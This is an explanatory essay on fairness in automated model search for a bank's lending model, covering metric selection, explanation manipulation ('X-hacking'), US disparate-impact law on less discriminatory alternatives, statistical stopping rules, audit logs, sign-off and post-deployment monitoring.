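For 94.51 per cent of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores differed by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. One model, chosen because its spread was typical, had a gap of 0.64 when all groups were compared separately and 0.02 when everyone who was not white was merged into one group.

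Not all of this spread reflects hidden discrimination. The smallest racial group made up about 0.01 per cent of the data, so its rates can be extreme by chance. Comparing every group separately can therefore exaggerate the gap, while merging groups can hide it. But a firm could quickly try all 28 evaluations, since none requires retraining, and publish the most favourable result.

### X-hacking

Explanations of a model are open to the same manipulation. SHAP values, a common kind of explanation, divide a prediction among the input columns. For one applicant, income might add 12 percentage points to the predicted chance of repayment, and existing debts might subtract 5. A bank accused of discrimination might want to show that sex contributes almost nothing.

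X-hacking means searching through accurate models for one with the desired explanation (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, *X-Hacking*, 2025). It works when columns share information. Suppose a model takes 2 points off women's scores, and another column, perhaps job title, matches sex exactly. The model can put the whole penalty on either sex or job title, and each applicant gets the same score either way. If the penalty is on job title, the explanation shows no effect of sex. Sharma and colleagues argue that if the columns are independent, nobody can shift the explanation without changing accuracy.

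One study used 23 public tabular datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The baseline was a random forest with default settings, and any model at least as accurate counted as "defensible". The aim was to find a defensible model in which the baseline's most important column was no longer among the three most important.

In the simple version, auto-sklearn ran for an hour per dataset, optimising accuracy alone, and the results were examined afterwards. This approach failed on about a third of the datasets. On a similar share, nearly every model that beat the baseline had different top columns, so even an honest analyst could have reported a different explanation. The direction of an effect could also change. In heart disease data, several models more accurate than the baseline reversed the apparent effect of height.

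In the directed version, a Bayesian search maximised accuracy and minimised the target column's average SHAP value at the same time. It found a suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets. Fourteen of those took under six minutes each, and the German credit data took 55 minutes.

They then gave the search 12 hours for each of the top four columns in every dataset, 92 columns in total. For 20 of them, neither the Bayesian search nor a random one found a defensible model. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that these columns resist X-hacking. But "defensible" refers only to accuracy, so the searches may have failed to match the baseline's accuracy.

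They report that Bayesian search was three times faster on average, but it is unclear how they calculated this. Where Bayesian search did better, it matched random search's best result about three hours early, and where random search did better, it led by about 55 minutes. The "three times" looks like the ratio of these two leads. Either way, Bayesian search, the better method, usually reached the misleading explanation first.

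Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. They suggest that a reviewer with the raw data could detect it by running a separate AutoML search and plotting the column's importance across many plausible pipelines. A reported value at the far end of this distribution would be suspicious. A reviewer could also compare the reported pipeline with common practice in the field. They do not test either check on hacked results. The plot would probably miss cases where most of the accurate models already give the convenient explanation, and its result depends on which pipelines the reviewer tries.

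### In defence of narrow metrics

The bank still has reason to measure fairness. Meta's system reduced the racial skew, and Rivas and Frank's limit halved the parity gap while keeping part of the gain in robustness. A search with no fairness metric can return models with much larger gaps.

Tuning by hand has the same faults, and they are harder to see. An analyst can try ten models, keep the one with the most convenient gap or explanation, and forget the other nine. A search program can record every candidate with its settings and scores, so an auditor can later check what the bank rejected. For this check to work, the log has to include abandoned searches and be stored where nobody can edit it.

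### Testing the countermeasures

Withholding some metrics from the search and then calculating them for the finalists can reveal pipelines that do well only on the metrics they were optimised for. If the bank searched on the parity gap, it could withhold the true positive rates, the total number of approvals and robust accuracy. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiments with coding agents, extra benchmarks showed that a method worked well only on the benchmark it was optimised for.

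A withheld metric can reveal only problems that someone thought to measure, and like a test set, it becomes less reliable if the bank rejects a finalist and searches again. The bank should also look at the rates themselves instead of another gap. In Rivas and Frank's small network, the difference in true positive rate reversed direction after the limit but stayed almost the same size, so a check of its size alone would have missed the change.

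Reporting results for each group, next to those of an ordinary model, exposes levelling down immediately. Anyone can see the difference between 40 and 30 per cent becoming 30 and 30, and becoming 40 and 40. The bank can also turn this into a constraint. Tan and colleagues define "no harm" as

$$R_a(h) \le R_a(h_{\text{ordinary}}) \quad \text{for every group } a,$$

where $R_a$ is the average loss in group $a$ and $h$ is the new model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes a similar baseline for each group, with equal benefits required only as long as no group falls below it. (The printed rule has "better off" where the argument needs "worse off".)

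A no-harm rule treats the ordinary model as a fair baseline. If that model favours Group 1 because of past discrimination, the rule protects that advantage. The rule also protects only the groups on the list, and it would exclude many of the transfers that Chen, Li and colleagues found on tabular data. For the bank, it makes more sense as a warning that someone has to answer than as an automatic veto.

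A minimax objective minimises the loss of the worst-off group, so increasing the better-off group's loss does not improve the objective. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) supports this with a theoretical model of decisions about two groups. In that model, giving more weight to the worst-off group never lowers either group's acceptance rate, but giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's rate.

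The experimental evidence is weaker. GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on the worst-off group, raised that group's result on only two of Tan and colleagues' seven datasets, while RandAugment, which does not use groups, raised it on six. A bank may therefore do better to use the worst-off group's result as the search score and use the search to choose the training method. This score is noisy when the group is small, and it depends on someone having defined the right groups.

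Publishing all candidates and all evaluations makes selective reporting much harder. Simson and colleagues recommend it, and their results suggest that a full grid is often unnecessary. When they used a random 1 per cent of their models, about 600, their estimates of which decisions affected fairness most barely changed. The sample has to be random. A Bayesian search concentrates on candidates that score well, so its log is not a representative sample of the alternatives. A firm can still bias the list by choosing what goes into the search space.

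Publishing the list conflicts with private tuning, because the privacy guarantee covers only the winner. The bank could let an auditor inspect the list in confidence, but that disclosure also counts towards the privacy loss.

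## Deciding when to stop searching and accept a model

Each extra candidate takes computation and gives the search another chance to choose a model because of a lucky or misleading score. But the extra candidate might also approve more people in Group 2 with no loss of accuracy. The bank needs a reason for stopping where it does, and in the United States a court could ask for that reason.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

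Equally accurate models can treat groups very differently. The bank's first model made 30 mistakes on 200 applicants and approved 62 people in Group 1 and 36 in Group 2, a gap of 26 points. Suppose a second model refuses ten people in Group 1 who would repay and approves five who would default. In Group 2, it refuses six who would repay and approves nine who would default. It also makes 30 mistakes and, like the first model, approves 84 people who would repay and 14 who would default, so the bank's profit should be about the same. But it approves 55 people in Group 1 and 43 in Group 2, a gap of only 12 points.

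The second model matters because of US law on disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group, even unintentionally. In court, the plaintiff first shows the disparity. The lender then has to show that its model meets a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. If the lender succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice, called a less discriminatory alternative, would meet the same need with less disparity.

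Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that lenders, employers and landlords should have a duty to look for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one with a disparate impact. They expect such a model to exist in almost all cases. Applicants lack the data and computing resources to find it, whereas developers already compare many candidate models for accuracy. Under the proposal, a lender defending its model would have to show that it had made a reasonable search. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote.

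The article's main case is Upstart, a lending company that agreed in 2020 to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for black applicants than for white applicants. It then tried different subsets of the input columns and different hyperparameters, and found several alternatives with smaller disparities. By then almost two years had passed, and Upstart had already replaced the model. Upstart also rejected the monitor's approach, saying the alternatives would make its predictions unacceptably less accurate. Two of the article's authors advised a civil rights organisation that was party to the agreement, so they are not neutral observers.

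### Objections to the duty

The dispute at Upstart was about what counts as equal performance. The monitor calculated an uncertainty interval around the original model's score and treated any alternative within it as equivalent. If a bank's original model were 85 per cent accurate on 2,200 applicants, the 95 per cent interval would be about 1.5 points either way, so an alternative with 83.6 per cent accuracy would count as equivalent.

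That test favors the alternative, because both models are scored on the same people. If they disagree about 88 applicants and the original is right about 60 of them, the alternative is 1.5 points less accurate. The standard error of this difference is about 0.4 points, so the alternative is almost certainly worse. The bank might still accept the loss, but it should know how much accuracy it is giving up. A margin of zero, however, is too strict. Black and colleagues point out that a firm that insists on identical performance would rarely adopt any alternative, so they want firms to justify the margin they choose.

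Another objection is that the duty may be unlawful. In 2023, the Supreme Court ruled against affirmative action in college admissions, and comparing models by race might look similar. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the article, replies that the ruling rests on a constitutional clause that does not apply directly to private firms, and that a developer who compares models makes no decision about an individual applicant because of race. But it concedes that training a model to equalise selection rates may raise legal concerns. By this reasoning, a search that only tunes ordinary hyperparameters, as FairBO does, carries less legal risk than one that includes certain mitigation steps.

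The most practical objection is that a search might never end, since the next model could always be fairer. Black and colleagues answer that firms should take reasonable steps and spend more when the disparity is larger. They mention a vendor, FairPlay, that found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300. A standard of reasonableness leaves open whether a bank should stop after 100, 300 or 3,000 searches.

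### What a search can find

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, separate the question of whether a fairer model exists from the question of whether anyone can find it. They measure a model's usefulness to the firm as its true positive rate minus $\lambda$ times its false positive rate, where $\lambda$ is the relative cost of a false positive. Suppose Group 1 has the higher base rate. Some rule with no disparity then matches the firm's current model if that model's usefulness is at most

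$$U^{*} = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\ \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right](p_1 - p_2),$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would and would not repay, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the base rates.

The bank has 100 applicants in each group, of whom 60 would repay in one group and 40 in the other. With $\lambda = 1$, the limit is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$. The bank's first model has a true positive rate of 84 per cent and a false positive rate of 14 per cent, so its usefulness is 0.70, which is below the limit. Differing base rates therefore do not force this bank to accept a gap to keep its current performance. However, the theorem assumes knowledge of who would repay, which is not available in any real search.

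Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But a firm with full information can efficiently find a rule as close to the best one as it likes. If the law ignored tiny improvements, the difficulty of finding the best rule would be a poor excuse for stopping the search early.

They tested what a simple search achieves with ordinary data. For each model type and search method, they trained 10,000 models on Adult (the census income data) or the German credit data. The models differed only in the random sample of training rows or in the random seed. Each simulated search drew up to 100 models from this pool and kept the one with the smallest gap on evaluation data. The researchers then measured its gap on separate test data and repeated the search 2,000 times. The first two columns of results compare the chosen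 model with the average model in its search.

| Data and model | Change in gap | Change in usefulness | Chosen model had the smallest test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 points | −1.1 points | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 points | −1.9 points | 64% |
| Adult, random forest, new samples | −1.0 points | +1.2 points | 37% |
| Adult, random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +1.3 points | 30% |
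| German, decision tree | −0.2 points | −0.1 points | 1.1% |
| German, logistic regression | −1.4 points | −0.6 points | 1.8% |
| German, random forest, new samples | −0.6 points | +0.3 points | 1.3% |
| German, random forest, new seeds | +0.2 points | −0.3 points | 0.4% |

All four reductions on Adult were statistically significant, but most were small. None of the reductions on the German data was significant. In a search of 100 models, a random pick would be the fairest on test data about 1 per cent of the time, and the searches on the German data hardly did better. The German data had so few records that the evaluation gap was almost useless for choosing which model to keep.

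These searches retrained only one type of model, so a wider search might find more. Still, the results suggest that even if a fairer model almost always exists, the bank may not have enough data to recognise it.

The same problem affects a plaintiff who offers an alternative model in court. By then, everyone has seen the bank's data, so there is no fresh data for a fair comparison. A plaintiff could propose a rule that approves exactly those who repaid in the bank's old data and everybody who applied later. This rule would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new, but it would be useless. Laufer and colleagues therefore argue that a court should ask how well a model can reasonably be expected to perform on new applicants. A complicated model may not be the better choice just because it beats a simple one on data both sides have seen.

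### A rule for stopping

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, turn the question of when to stop into a comparison of costs and benefits. Let $U_t$ be the true gap of the model that the firm would choose after training $t$ models. The firm may stop when

$$b \times \mathbb{E}\left[U_t - U_{t+1}\right] \le c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of training one more model and $b$ is the value of removing one whole unit of disparity, or 100 percentage points. The expectation takes account of the best measured gap so far. Suppose a model costs the bank \$50 and it values a unit of disparity at \$100,000, which is \$1,000 per point. The threshold is $50/100{,}000 = 0.0005$, or 0.05 percentage points. The bank can stop once it expects the next model to reduce the gap by no more than that.

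The bank cannot observe this expected gain, but it can calculate an upper bound. The gain equals the probability that the next model beats the best so far, times the average improvement when it does. The improvement cannot exceed the best gap so far, because the gap cannot fall below zero. For the probability, Hays and colleagues prove that, for $t > 1$, the bound

$$\bar{p}_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

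holds after every model at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bank can therefore check after each model and stop whenever it likes without invalidating the guarantee.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound after 100 models is 7.4 per cent. If the best gap is 5 points, the expected gain from another model is at most $0.074 \times 5 = 0.37$ points. This is well above the threshold of 0.05 points, so the bank has to keep searching. A regulator can also run the calculation backwards. If the bank stopped here, its evidence would justify stopping only for a firm that values a one-point reduction in disparity at no more than about \$135.

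The next table, calculated from the same formula, shows when the bank could stop at its own threshold.

| Best gap so far | Models needed | Training cost | Value of removing the whole gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 70 | \$3,500 | \$500 |
| 5 points | 985 | \$49,250 | \$5,000 |
| 10 points | 2,128 | \$106,400 | \$10,000 |

In every row, training costs at least seven times what the bank says it would pay to remove the gap. Changing the cost or the value changes the number of models but not this pattern. The rule does not minimise the bank's total costs, and Hays and colleagues do not claim that it does. The bank spends much of the money on proving that further search is not worthwhile, which might suit a bank facing a lawsuit better than one with a small loan book.

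Stronger assumptions reduce the number of models that must be tried before stopping. If better models are at least as rare as slightly worse ones, the average improvement is at most half the best gap. A bank with a gap of 5 points can then stop after about 450 models instead of 985, but it would have to defend that assumption.

In experiments by Hays and colleagues, the stopping rule generally continued for tens of models too long. They used Adult, employment data from Alabama and mortgage data from New York, drew samples of 3,000 records, and trained 5,000 models per sample with each of three methods. The gap often varied by about 20 points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, one more model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a point on average, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The rule overran by more with logistic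 regression and on the mortgage data.

Sixty models is not a safe standard for lenders. Real credit models often use hundreds of thousands of records or more, and the researchers expect retraining to make less difference at that scale, though FairPlay's experience suggests otherwise. The academic evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, and Solon Barocas is an author of every study of less discriminatory algorithms described here.

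A more serious limit is that the guarantee assumes each model is drawn independently from a procedure fixed in advance. Random stopping in private tuning has the same limit. Random search qualifies, even if it picks the type of model and the hyperparameters at random, but Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search do not. Hays and colleagues say that covering them would probably require new mathematics.

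A bank could work around this by running an adaptive search first, fixing the best configuration, and then retraining it with random seeds under the stopping rule. The guarantee would cover only the second stage. It would show that retraining this configuration further is not worth the money, but a different model or a new data source might still be fairer. The bank could then spend its effort on those instead.

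The guarantee also does not certify the chosen model's gap, which selection may have made look too small. Applying the rule to measured gaps requires a further assumption, roughly that this underestimate does not shrink as the search continues.

### The law in late 2026

US agencies have changed their position repeatedly. Hays and colleagues quote the housing department as saying in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative, but in 2023 that some added cost does not rule out an alternative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau called on lenders to search for alternatives. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate impact liability, so the earlier statements are a poor guide to what federal regulators will now demand.

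An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and workers can still sue. In lending, more of the test comes from regulations and agency guidance, which are easier to change. A US bank should therefore have its lawyers check the current wording to confirm whether the duty still applies.

States and cities have their own rules. Laufer and colleagues list New Jersey's January 2025 guidance among official statements that firms should look for less discriminatory alternatives. New York City's Local Law 144 provides for bias audits of automated hiring tools.

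The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone sues. According to Narayanan (2025), *Designing for Ethical AI*, the Act requires human oversight, explainability, reduction of bias and continuous monitoring after deployment for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act also classes credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). A bank that builds a model now may well still be using it when the duties take effect.

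### What to fix before the search

The bank should write down its fairness test and other requirements before it sees any candidate model. The entries for the loan model are invented.

| Decision | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Repaid in full, at most three months late |
| Fairness limit | Demographic parity gap of at most 5 points |
| Equal accuracy | At most 0.5 points below the current model, on the same applicants |
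| Attack limit | Stated income raised by up to 5 per cent |
| Stopping rule | \$50 per model, \$1,000 per point of disparity, 5 per cent chance of error |
| Checks withheld from the search | True positive rates and total approvals |
| Final test data | 790 people in the smaller group and 7,900 in the larger |

The bank also has to know who belongs to which group. Black and colleagues explain that, as of 2024, the US Regulation B generally barred lenders from asking applicants about race or sex, with exceptions, while mortgage lenders had to collect some of this information. Other lenders may have to infer group membership, for example from names and addresses, and errors will distort the measured gap. The bank should restrict access to this information so that nobody uses it for anything else.

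### The log and the final tests

The log should record each candidate's settings, scores and random seed, and the reason for rejecting it. Black and colleagues also want firms to record why they believed they had searched enough, and the stopping rule can provide that reason.

Such a log carries a legal risk, because a plaintiff could present a rejected model with a smaller gap as proof that the bank knew of a better option. In the random forest searches on Adult, the chosen model was the fairest on test data less than 40 per cent of the time. Even a bank that searches honestly will usually reject some model that later turns out to be fairer. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms merely for having rejected such a model. The bank can protect itself by recording each score as it stood on the day of the decision.

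When the search ends, the bank runs the final tests once, on the chosen model only. With the test data in the table, the standard error of the gap is about 1.8 points. If the measured gap is about 2 points or less, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound is within the limit of 5 and the model passes. If the gap is above about 8 points, the model clearly fails. Between those values, the result is undecided, and collecting data on more applicants is better than starting a new search.

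The bank runs the withheld checks and a strong attack at the same stage, and recalculates the privacy guarantee if it promised one. The search must also be allowed to end without a model. Black and colleagues argue that some models are too inaccurate and discriminatory to use, even after a thorough search for alternatives.

### Who signs

At least two people should approve the model. Someone responsible for lending policy should sign off on the choice of outcome, metric and limit, because these are judgements about the bank's obligations. Someone who did not run the search should sign off on the tests and have the authority to stop the launch. Both need to examine more than the top leaderboard score.

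In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists decide whether to trust an AutoML system, and defined trust as willingness to deploy its model. They first watched four graduate students use four commercial tools. All four students struggled to understand what the tools had done, and one said they would not use one of the tools for that reason. In a later experiment, adding charts of the data and a picture of how the system built new columns raised people's ratings of trust and understanding. When participants sorted kinds of information by importance, they put performance metrics and visualisations first.

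Higher trust is good only if the model is trustworthy. A chart of the data could reassure a reviewer without helping her notice that one group has only 40 people. And if performance metrics matter most to reviewers, a pipeline that scores well for a bad reason is more likely both to be chosen by the search and to be accepted by reviewers. The study is from 2020 and concerned data scientists, so it is weak evidence of how a lending manager would react today.

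Narayanan evaluated eight AutoML tools from the point of view of a hiring manager without technical training, using inspections, simulated walkthroughs, and fairness tests on hiring data. Many interfaces encouraged users to rely too heavily on the model's output. Few showed fairness warnings, most gave users no meaningful way to change fairness settings, and actions that affected fairness often left no trace. These findings give good reason to expect over-trust, but the thesis does not measure how often managers approve a biased model.

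The bank should therefore not rely on the tool's summary screen. It could give the second signer a page comparing each group's approvals, errors and size with those for the current model, and ask for a written reason to accept the new one. It could also occasionally submit a model with a known fault to see whether the signer notices.

### After deployment

The bank can calculate the gap in approval rates every month, because this needs no repayment records. True positive rates are much harder to track, because loans take years to repay and good repayment among approved borrowers does not show that the model treats refused applicants fairly.

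Monthly checks also need a sensible alarm level. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms. Lowering the chance per check to 0.4 per cent reduces the yearly chance to about 5 per cent, but the bank will be slower to notice a real change.

If an alarm is real, the bank should investigate and run a new search. Black and colleagues would also expect a new search whenever the bank retrains the model or researchers develop better methods. Each search needs fresh test data, so the bank should keep setting some aside while the current model is in use.
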